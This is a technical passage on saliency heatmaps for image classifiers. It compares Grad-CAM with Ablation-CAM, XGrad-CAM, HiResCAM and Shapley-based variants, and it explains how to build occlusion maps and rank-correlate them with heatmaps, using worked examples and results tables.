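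Channels also interact. Suppose one channel detects ears with activation 1, another detects whiskers with activation 2, and the score is the smaller of the two activations. The gradient for whiskers is zero because a small change in that activation doesn't change the score. But removing either channel reduces the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to twice the score. Each drop therefore measures the effect of removing one channel while all the others stay, which isn't necessarily that channel's share of the score.

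### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, replace the gradient with the result of removing the channel. The weight is the relative drop in the class score:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}}{y^c}$$

Here $y^c_{\setminus k}$ is the score after setting channel $k$ to zero. The weights in network A are 8/11 for channel 1 and 3/11 for channel 2, so channel 2 no longer disappears. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes a version of this weight as the slope over the whole interval from the actual activations down to zero. A gradient is the slope at a single point, so saturation distorts it more.

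This requires one forward pass per channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, although each pass can start at the chosen layer.

The relative drop also has the wrong units for a weight, because it already reflects how active the channel is and the heatmap multiplies it by the activations again. In network A, the channels contribute 7 × 8/11 ≈ 5.1 and 6 × 3/11 ≈ 1.6 to the sum of the heatmap, a ratio of 3.1 to 1, but removing them lowers the score by 8 and 3, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Dividing each drop by the sum of the channel's activations, instead of by the score, gives weights of 8/7 and 3/6 and makes the contributions exactly 8 and 3.

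In their supplement, Desai and Ramaswamy compare the heatmaps by keeping only the highest-ranked pixels of each ImageNet image and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. The table gives the average drop, where smaller is better.

| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.45% | 40.28% |
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.19% | 81.32% |
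| AlexNet | 50% | 76.62% | 80.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% |

On average, Ablation-CAM does better than Grad-CAM by 4 to 6 percentage points on the two networks that end in several fully connected layers. On ResNet-50, the difference is under one point. Desai and Ramaswamy expected the two methods to perform almost alike there because ResNet-50 doesn't end in several fully connected layers. The small remaining gap may come from the extra factor of activation in Ablation-CAM's weight. Grad-CAM still did better on many individual images. On VGG-16 with 30% of the pixels, it did better on 32.79% of images and Ablation-CAM on 48.91%.

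### XGrad-CAM and its two axioms

Whereas Ablation-CAM measures removal directly, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, start from what the weights ought to satisfy and look for gradients that come close. They propose two axioms. Sensitivity requires each channel's contribution to the heatmap to equal the cost of removing it, and conservation requires all the contributions to add up to the score:

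$$\sum_{i,j} \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}, \qquad \sum_k\sum_{i,j} \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = y^c$$

When feature maps interact, no set of weights can satisfy both sensitivity and conservation. In the example of ears and whiskers, sensitivity requires contributions that add up to twice the score, which violates conservation. Fu and colleagues therefore choose weights that minimise the total violation of the two conditions.

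They first show that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the score equals the sum of gradient times activation over all cells and channels, plus a term that comes from the biases. Two quantities stand in the way of an exact solution. One is this bias term, and the other reflects how removing a channel changes the gradients of the remaining channels. In 1,000 images, both were small on average in the last convolutional layers of several well-known networks, so the researchers ignore them. The bias term is large in earlier layers, which makes the method unsuitable there. The solution is

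$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

XGrad-CAM still averages the gradients, but cells with higher activations count for more. For channel 1 of network A, the weight is (4 × 2 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0)/7 = 8/7. For channel 2, it is (0 × (−1) + 3 × 1)/6 = 3/6. The contributions are 8 and 3, which match the drops in score from removing each channel and add up to the score of 11.

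Fu and colleagues measured violations of both axioms on the last layer of VGG-16 with the ImageNet validation images. Their sensitivity error is the total mismatch between each feature map's contribution and the drop in score when that map is removed, divided by the total drop. Their conservation error is the mismatch between the sum of the heatmap and the score, divided by the score. They also masked the regions with the top 20% of heatmap values and recorded the relative drop in confidence, where a larger drop is better. The methods they compared include Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses only positive gradients, and the version of Ablation-CAM that divides by the sum of activations.

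| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error | Confidence drop | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.469 | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 0.494 | 0.022 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 | 0.484 | 0.735 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.491 | 0.021 |

The sensitivity column is the most direct evidence on whether Grad-CAM's weights capture the effect of a channel's presence. In VGG-16, the contributions differ from the score drops caused by removing each channel by almost a third of the drops' total size. They are a rough guide to what each channel adds, and the figure doesn't measure whether the top five channels are the right ones. Ablation-CAM's error is zero by construction, and XGrad-CAM's errors are low partly because its formula minimises them. Still, XGrad-CAM's low errors suggest that uneven gradients cause most of Grad-CAM's error in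 this layer. Saturation can't be the main cause, because it would affect XGrad-CAM just as much.

Better weights made little difference to the masking test, raising the confidence drop by about two percentage points. Grad-CAM++ had the largest drop despite very large errors on both axioms. But when five people had to identify which of two classes a visualisation highlighted, Grad-CAM++ scored about 0.31, compared with about 0.70 for each of the other three methods. As in the localisation test, a map that covers the object can do well on ImageNet whatever its weights mean.

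For networks with CAM's architecture, Fu and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and their version of Ablation-CAM give the same map at the last layer. Elsewhere, even an ideal weight per channel can highlight the wrong cells, because these methods apply one coefficient to the entire feature map, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

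### Channels that share the work

Removing channels one at a time can also miss their importance when they duplicate each other. Suppose the score is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both channels have an activation of 1. Removing either channel leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Ablation-CAM would give each channel a weight of zero, as would Grad-CAM.

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, solve this with the Shapley value, treating each channel as a player that is either present or absent. A channel's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the channels join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the example, whichever channel joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. The ears and whiskers also get 1/2 each. The shares always add up to the full score minus the score with no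 channels, which Ablation-CAM's weights generally don't.

The exact calculation is infeasible for hundreds of channels, so Jung and Oh sampled the orders. On VGG-16, increasing the sample from 1 to 100 orders reduced the average drop in confidence from 22.93% to 16.71% on the PASCAL VOC images, but only from 28.16% to 27.48% on ImageNet. With 512 channels, 100 orders require about 51,200 forward passes per image. Their practical method, LIFT-CAM, approximates the shares with a single modified backward pass and is exact if everything after the chosen layer is linear.

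Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, handle duplicate channels by removing them together. For each channel, they group the 5% of channels with the most similar feature maps. They then average the drop in the score when the whole group is switched off with the score when only that group is switched on. On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, they deleted the most highlighted regions step by step and computed the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.1117, XGrad-CAM 0.1072, Ablation-CAM 0.1013 and FD-CAM 0.1001. FD-CAM also mixes in Grad-CAM's weights, so its narrow lead over Ablation-CAM may not come from grouping.

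More recent work confirms that redundancy matters when interpreting a removal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised network and concludes that a removal without effect is not, by itself, evidence that a component is unimportant. In an experiment reported in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), the researchers reconstructed an image from each channel and ranked the channels by how much of the reconstruction's energy fell on the tail of a Birman cat. After they removed 70% of the channels, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the highest-ranked channels went first, 0.88 if the lowest-ranked went first and 0.83 if the order was random. The ranking carried information, but a network that still gives 0.83 after losing 70% of its channels at random would probably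 barely react to losing one.

The random order is an essential control. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) used a similar one to study how heatmaps' evaluation scores depend on particular channels. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM kept only about 0.4 of its original score after the researchers removed channels chosen because they supported the network's prediction. When they removed the same number of channels at random, the methods they tested kept about 0.995 of their scores on average.

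Neither experiment ranked channels by Grad-CAM's weights, but the same design would test those weights. The test would rank an image's channels by weight times summed activation, remove them cumulatively in descending, ascending and random order, and plot the class score after each step. If the score falls no faster in descending order than in random order, the weights are a poor guide to what the channels contribute. Cumulative removal also reveals duplicate channels that single removals miss, as long as the ranking places them close together.

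## Whether the highlighted regions were used by the network

Even a perfect weight for every channel would leave open where in the image the network found its evidence. The layers after the feature maps may use a feature in one part of the grid and ignore it in another, as the linear layer of network A does with the bottom row. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the two channels gives the points that each cell supplies to the score of 11. They appear here on the left, with the Grad-CAM heatmap on the right:

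$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom left cell is half as bright as the brightest cell, although the network multiplies its activations by zero. The top right cell adds 3 points to the score but is completely dark. Averaging the gradients causes both errors, because it spreads channel 1's weight over both rows and cancels channel 2's weight.

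In network B, the same heatmap is exact because every cell of channel 1 has a slope of 1. The cells contribute 4, 0, 2 and 1 points.

Draelos and Carin describe the limitation in general terms. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's feature map by one number, which either keeps the sign of every value or reverses them all. A single number therefore can't reproduce the effect of later layers that strengthen a channel in one corner and reverse its effect in another.

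### HiResCAM

The remedy that Draelos and Carin propose, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In network A, this gives 8, 3, 0 and 0, the points that the cells supply. The proof that it always does so for networks ending in one linear layer takes two steps. Such a network computes its score as

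$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the trained weight from one cell of one channel to class $c$. The gradient with respect to that cell is therefore $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, and substituting it into the definition of $H^c_{ij}$ gives exactly the terms that the network adds up for cell $(i,j)$. The whole map sums to the score minus the bias, and setting one cell to zero in every channel lowers the score by exactly $H^c_{ij}$.

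Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) derived the same formula for VGG-16 in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* by approximating the network's fully connected layers with a first-order expansion. They argue that a separate coefficient for each cell follows naturally from the math, and that using one coefficient per channel is an extra assumption.

A HiResCAM value is the sum of all the channels' contributions in a cell, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. If one channel adds 5 points and another subtracts 5, the cell's value is zero even though both channels used it. The network may therefore have used a cell that looks dark, even before ReLU, and anyone asking what the network used should look at the channels separately.

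Draelos and Carin tested how far Grad-CAM departs from the cells' real contributions in trained networks. They altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one linear layer without global average pooling, and trained both to recognise the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2012. They then measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each heatmap and the locations the network used. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet. HiResCAM's average distance was 0 for every class.

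The zeros were guaranteed because the researchers defined the locations used as the cells' contributions to the score, which is what HiResCAM computes. The Grad-CAM figures are more informative, since they show that training didn't make the weights within each channel equal and that averaging changed the heatmaps for all 20 classes. It is harder to tell how serious the changes were, because this kind of distance depends on the size of the grid and the scaling of the maps.

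The researchers also showed online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the altered ResNet, one from each method. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers named Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% named HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with human-drawn object outlines. In this architecture, averaging therefore made the heatmaps more plausible but less faithful. In one example that Draelos and Carin worked through, averaging gave more emphasis to channels that happened to cover more of the object.

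The difference can also make a network look worse than it is. The same researchers computed both kinds of heatmap for a network that had found two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap could conclude that the network relied on irrelevant anatomy.

### Checking the architecture

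*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, calls Grad-CAM architecture-agnostic and recommends that researchers report which layer they used. Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for almost any convolutional network, but the meaning of the heatmap's locations depends on the architecture, so one should list every operation between the chosen feature maps and the class score before trusting a highlight's position.

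| What follows the chosen feature maps | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer | Exact contribution of each cell, up to a constant | Same map |
| Global average pooling, then several layers | Averaging loses nothing, but the cells need not add up to the score | Same map |
| One linear layer with a separate weight for each cell | Can highlight unused cells and miss used ones | Exact contribution of each cell |
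| Several fully connected layers | Can highlight unused cells and miss used ones | Approximate, but zero for cells that cannot affect the score |
| More convolutional layers | Can highlight unused cells and miss used ones | Approximate, but zero for cells that cannot affect the score |

The standard forms of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet belong in the first row, so Grad-CAM's averaging causes no error at the layer that feeds their pooling. Switching to HiResCAM makes no difference at that layer.

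The second row applies to many adapted networks, because people who retrain a ResNet for a new task often replace its final linear layer with two or three layers. The gradient is still the same in every cell of a channel, because the score depends on the channel only through its mean. But the later layers can saturate, so the map may overstate or understate how much each channel matters.

VGG-16 and AlexNet are in the fourth row, and any network moves to the fifth when someone computes a heatmap from an earlier layer to get finer detail. Draelos and Carin give no guarantee for either method in these cases. They know of no gradient-based method that reliably highlights only the locations the network used, for every architecture and layer. For sensitive applications, they recommend CAM on a network with the architecture CAM requires, or HiResCAM on one that ends in a single linear layer.

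HiResCAM always gives a value of zero to a cell that cannot affect the score, because that cell's gradient is zero. But it also gives zero to a saturated cell, whose gradient is zero even when removing the cell would change the score.

When the architecture is unfamiliar, it is useful to check whether the gradients within each channel are equal, apart from rounding. The backward pass already computes a gradient for every cell. If the gradients are equal, averaging has no effect on the map. If they vary, as in channel 2 of network A (−1, 1, 0 and 0), it is worth computing both heatmaps from the same gradients and comparing them. A highlight that appears only in the Grad-CAM version is suspect.

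### DiFull

Error in real networks is hard to measure because nobody knows beforehand which parts of an image a network used. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) avoids this problem with DiFull, a test in which some parts of the image cannot affect the score. DiFull arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph gets its own copy of the layers that compute the class scores. The score from the top left copy therefore depends only on the top left photograph, and any highlight on the other three is an error.

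The researchers used ImageNet photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. They put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to test whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class, including things the score doesn't depend on. They computed 2,000 heatmaps per method and measured the share of each map's positive values that fell on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly bright one scores 0.25.

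Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class. Its final-layer maps scored lower here than on a more conventional grid test, where all four photographs show different classes and the network processes the grid as a whole. Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ made the same error because they also use one weight per channel. Multiplying gradients by activations at the final layer, which amounts to HiResCAM, gave near-perfect scores. The small remaining losses came from enlarging the grid, which spreads values across the borders between photographs.

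The fault appeared even in ResNet-152, whose standard form is in the first row of the table. DiFull pools the cells of each photograph separately, so for the top left score, a channel's gradient has one value in the top left quarter of the grid and is zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which gives a quarter of the true value, and uses this weight in all four quarters. If the two photographs of the class were identical, their highlights would be identical, and the localization score could not exceed 0.5.

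Rao and colleagues call DiFull a coarse sanity check that a faithful method must pass, though passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful. A map could score 1 by highlighting the correct photograph evenly, without showing which parts of it the network used. The test also uses a network that nobody would deploy. In an ordinary ResNet, two animals of the same class both contribute to the score, so a heatmap that highlights both is correct. Grad-CAM's failure in DiFull is therefore a warning about networks whose later layers treat positions differently, but it isn't evidence against last-layer heatmaps from a standard ResNet. A milder version of the test, in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the final layers are separate, gave similar results.

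### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a more natural case, in which the fully connected layers of a single network ignore part of the grid. They first prove a result about an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ channels, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. All the linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the grid are zero. The other weights and the filters are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. For more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value of any cell satisfies

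$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^c_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are the numbers of cells per channel before and after pooling, and $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image that the filter covers at that cell. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black. It is the same for the bottom half, which cannot affect the score, as for the top half, and it grows with the number of channels.

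The bottom half gets positive values because each importance weight is an average over the whole channel. This average comes entirely from weights in the top half, but Grad-CAM multiplies it by the activations in both halves. With random weights, a cell's total is as likely to be negative as positive, and ReLU removes the negative totals, so the average heatmap value is positive. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM's formula doesn't keep highlights out of unused regions, but it doesn't predict what a trained network's heatmap will look like.

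Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed the final pooling layer, leaving feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the first fully connected layer, so only the top five rows could affect the score. The receptive fields of the fifth row are 196 pixels high and centred 72 pixels from the top of the image, so they extend down to row 170. The lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, therefore had no effect on any class score. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

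The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. For the first set, they pasted together strips of two ImageNet photographs. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another. For each image, they divided the L2 norm of the heatmap within the unseen strip by the L2 norm of the whole heatmap. The table gives the average ratio in percent.

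| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These percentages are ratios of norms, which square the heatmap's values, so an evenly bright heatmap would score 49% (the square root of 54/224) even though the strip covers only 24% of the image. A score of 22.7% means that about 5% of the heatmap's summed squares fall in the strip. Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlighted the part of the image that the network could use, but a visible share of its highlighting fell in the unseen strip. The images also made this error likely, since each had an animal of the right class in that strip. Grass or floor there would probably activate the relevant channels less.

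XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM estimate a channel's contribution better than Grad-CAM, but they did about as badly. This is expected because even a more accurate weight applies to the whole channel, including the cells that the network ignores.

HiResCAM's zeros again follow from its definition, because the gradients in the lowest nine rows of cells are zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report that its heatmaps were blank in the lowest 136 pixel rows, or 61% of the image. But the network could use 82 of those rows, because the receptive fields of the top five rows of cells extend that far down. HiResCAM was right about which cells the network used, but someone looking at the enlarged heatmap would wrongly rule out any influence from more than a third of the image.

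### From cells to pixels

The proofs for CAM and HiResCAM concern the cells of the grid. Enlarging the grid adds the assumption that each cell stands for the square of pixels at the same relative position. Draelos and Carin consider this assumption acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues dispute it in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023). They study networks that classify an image by comparing its cells with stored parts of training images and display the similarities as enlarged heatmaps, much like Grad-CAM's.

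Their first objection is that enlarging the heatmap ignores the network's architecture. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature maps, a highlight that belonged in the top right corner would appear in the bottom left, and nothing in the method would reveal the mistake. Ordinary classifiers don't do this, so the objection about receptive fields is more practical. In most of the networks that earlier work had used for this purpose, the average receptive field of a cell covered the whole image. The smallest average was about 70% of the image, for VGG-19. Carmichael and colleagues question whether it is fair to mark about 5% of the image as the source of a value that may depend on all of it. They add that smooth interpolation leads non-experts to believe that the method computed a value for every pixel.

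However, pixels in a receptive field don't all matter equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains why by counting the paths from each input to the output. With two stacked layers of filters three cells wide, the central input reaches the output cell along three paths and each outermost input along only one. As more layers are added, the path counts approach a Gaussian curve. In a simple stack of $n$ such layers, the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to $n$, but the width of the Gaussian grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the part of the field that matters becomes a shrinking fraction of it.

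The image region that influences a cell can still be much larger than the cell's square. Kim and colleagues measured the average influence of each pixel on the last feature maps of VGG-16 and fitted a Gaussian with standard deviations of 31.8 and 33.4 pixels along the two axes. Under this fit, only about 4% of a cell's sensitivity falls within its own 16-pixel square, and 95% of it spreads over roughly 130 pixels along each axis. The sensitivity peaks at the right place, but a sharp-edged highlight on a dog's ear could easily reflect the whole head. The measurement uses gradients, so it describes the effect of small changes to pixels. It is also averaged over many images, and the distribution for a particular image may differ.

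Kim and colleagues therefore replaced ordinary interpolation with Gaussian upsampling, which spreads each cell's value over the image with the measured widths. They combined it with unaveraged gradients and no ReLU, then kept the top 50% of pixels in each PASCAL VOC image and measured how far VGG-16's confidence fell. The average drop was 39.86%, compared with 47.94% for Grad-CAM. Gaussian upsampling applied to Grad-CAM's map did worse than the combination.

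They also noticed that unaveraged gradients with a narrower, 20-pixel Gaussian produced heatmaps quite similar to Grad-CAM's. They conclude that averaging the gradients is a hidden form of smoothing whose strength the user cannot control. This fits the online workers' impression that Grad-CAM's highlights were smoother than HiResCAM's.

Even the centre of a cell's receptive field may not be where the enlarged heatmap puts it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the centre for cell $u$, counted from 0 along one side of the grid, as

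$$c_u = -P + u\,S + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

where $r$ is the width of the receptive field, $S$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells and $P$ the total padding, the margin of zeros that the layers add around the image, measured in input pixels. For VGG-16 after its final pooling, $r$ is 212, $S$ is 32 and $P$ is 90, so the first centre is at 15.5. This is the exact middle of the first 32-pixel square, which runs from pixel 0 to 31. For the ResNet-50 listed there, the values are 483, 32 and 239, and the first centre is at pixel 2. Standard enlargement still places the cell's value at 15.5, so the heatmap sits about 13 pixels too far down and to the right. That hardly matters for a dog that fills the frame, but it might for a small lesion or a distant traffic sign.

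Carmichael and colleagues calculate the exact receptive field of every cell and draw the cell's heat over that whole region, instead of enlarging the map. For a standard ResNet-50 at 224 × 224 pixels, the result would be correct but almost useless, because the receptive field of a central cell covers the entire image. They therefore also restrict the architecture to keep receptive fields small, and report accuracy competitive with similar networks. Restricting the architecture is not an option for someone who has to explain an existing network.

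For existing networks, a method that works directly on pixels can serve as a cross-check. Rao and colleagues computed integrated gradients, the path-based gradients that Integrated Grad-CAM uses, for the input pixels and smoothed the noisy result with a Gaussian kernel 129 pixels wide. This calculation passes through all the layers, and its heatmap does not need to be enlarged. They compared how well this method and final-layer Grad-CAM located the right photograph in grids of four photographs from different classes. Smoothing raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG-19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. If the two heatmaps for an image agree, that gives some support to the location of a highlight, though both methods rely on gradients and could share errors.

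For a standard ResNet, last-layer Grad-CAM supports the claim that the cells centred near the dog's head supplied most of the positive part of the score. Testing the stronger claim that the network relied on the head's pixels requires changing those pixels and running the network again.

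## Building an occlusion map and correlating it with the heatmap

The simplest way to change part of an image is to cover it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used this method to test whether their network was recognising objects or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

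They also tracked the feature map in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In a photograph of a car, this feature map responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to covering the wheel. The most active channel is therefore not always the most important one for the class, so a heatmap needs weights for its channels.

Zeiler and Fergus judged a few occlusion examples by eye. Selvaraju and colleagues made the test numerical by correlating occlusion maps with heatmaps.

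### The procedure

Write $I$ for the image and $I_{\setminus m}$ for the same image with patch $m$ covered. The test has six steps.

1. Run the network on the whole image, record the class score $y^c(I)$ and compute the heatmap for the same class.
2. Cover one patch with a fill value such as grey, run the network again and record the fall in the score, $O^c_m = y^c(I) - y^c(I_{\setminus m})$.
3. Move the patch by a fixed stride and repeat until the patches have covered the whole image. The grid of falls is the occlusion map.
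4. Bring the heatmap to the same grid, for example by averaging the enlarged heatmap over each patch.
5. Rank the values in each map and compute Spearman's correlation between the two sets of ranks.
6. Repeat this for many images and average the correlations.

A positive value in the occlusion map means that covering the patch lowered the score, so the patch supported the class. Subtracting the scores in the other order would reverse the sign of the correlation. The colours can also be confusing, because in the figures of Selvaraju and colleagues, blue marks the evidence for a class in the occlusion maps but red marks it in the Grad-CAM heatmaps.

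Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) use almost the same procedure in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide the image into non-overlapping patches and add up the heatmap's values within each one. Summing and averaging give the same ranking when all the patches are the same size.

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ranks. If $r_m$ is the rank of patch $m$ in the heatmap and $q_m$ its rank in the occlusion map, then

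$$\rho = \frac{\sum_m (r_m - \bar r)(q_m - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (r_m - \bar r)^2 \,\sum_m (q_m - \bar q)^2}}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar q$ are the average ranks. The result is 1 if both maps put the patches in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 on average for unrelated maps. Patches with equal values share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

### A worked example

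We can work through the calculation with networks A and B, the two small networks with the same Grad-CAM heatmap. We assume that covering a patch sets one cell to zero in both channels and leaves the other cells unchanged, so the score falls by the number of points that cell supplied.

| Cell | Heatmap | Rank | Fall in A | Rank | Fall in B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
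| Top right | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The average rank is 2.5 in every column. For network A, the heatmap's ranks differ from this average by 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the ranks of the falls differ from it by 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The correlation is

$$\rho_A = \frac{2.25 - 0.75 - 0.5 + 0.5}{\sqrt{5 \times 4.5}} = \frac{1.5}{4.74} \approx 0.32$$

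For network B, the ranks agree in every cell, so the correlation is 1. The test therefore distinguishes two networks that look the same from the heatmap alone. HiResCAM also does better than Grad-CAM on this test for network A, because its values are 8, 3, 0 and 0, and their correlation with the falls is 1.

Spearman's correlation suits this comparison because it uses ranks, and heatmaps have no natural scale. Dividing a map by its maximum or expressing the class score in different units doesn't change the order of the cells. But Spearman's correlation ignores how large the differences are. For network A, Pearson's correlation between the raw values is 0.66, about twice as high as Spearman's, because both maps have their largest value in the top left cell. Mixing up the second cell and the last affects Spearman's correlation more.

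### Patch size, stride and cost

An occlusion map takes one forward pass per patch, plus one on the uncovered image. The table gives the number of patches for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Patch width | Stride | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 56 | 16 |
| 32 | 32 | 49 |
| 64 | 8 | 441 |
| Any, centred on each pixel in turn | 1 | 50,176 |

The first row corresponds to the 16 patches that Hesse and colleagues use. The third is the setting that *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) used with networks that compare two images. The paper covered parts of one image and recorded how far its similarity to the other fell.

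Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass can stop at the chosen layer. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reports that in experiments on ImageNet-9, occlusion took 49 forward passes per image, while a simple gradient method took one forward and one backward pass. But occlusion needs only the network's output, with no access to its structure, weights or gradients, as Sammani and colleagues point out.

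A large patch covers several features at once, so a drop in the score cannot be traced to any one of them. A small patch may leave so much of the object visible that the score barely moves. In an appendix to an early version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared occlusion maps for "tiger cat" in a single photograph, using square masks 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. The smallest covers about 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image and the largest about 16%. They preferred 35 pixels as a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This supports using 35 pixels for a figure, but they didn't report how mask size affects the correlation with the heatmap.

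Hesse and colleagues studied the effect of patch count, using 4, 16 and 64 patches. More patches made the ranking harder to get right and lowered the correlations. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The order of the methods stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the results for 4 and 16 patches and 0.90 between those for 16 and 64. Coarse CAM-type heatmaps did slightly better with fewer patches. A correlation of 0.2 from 64 patches may be a better result than 0.3 from 16, so a correlation is hard to interpret without the number of patches.

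The stride also affects the edges of the image. With a 64-pixel mask that stays inside the image and moves 8 pixels at a time, 64 masks cover a pixel in the middle but only one covers a corner pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided this uneven coverage by padding the image with zeros, which let them make an occlusion map as large as the image.

### Comparing the maps at one resolution

The easiest comparison uses patches that line up with the cells of the heatmap. For a ResNet-50 with 7 × 7 cells, patches of 32 × 32 pixels give one score drop per cell, so neither map needs enlarging. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels do the same for the 14 × 14 cells of VGG-16, which takes 196 forward passes. Aligning the grids doesn't solve the receptive field problem, since a cell can still depend on pixels outside its own square.

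Enlarging both maps to the size of the image instead gives 50,176 pairs of values, but the heatmap still contains only 49 or 196 independent values, and interpolation determines the order of the pixels in between. A significance test that treated every pixel as a separate observation would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

Selvaraju and colleagues seem to have compared patches, because a workshop version of their paper describes the rank correlation as "between patch intensities". It doesn't explain how they computed the intensities.

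### Fill value

Filling a patch with zeros can make it grey or black. Networks usually receive images after a normalisation step that subtracts the average colour of the training images. Setting pixels to zero after this step gives the patch that average colour, roughly grey, while setting them to zero before it makes the patch black. Hesse and colleagues set them to zero after normalisation. The patch can also be filled from a blurred copy of the image or with random pixel values. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the random fill, a 2014 variation on the grey square.

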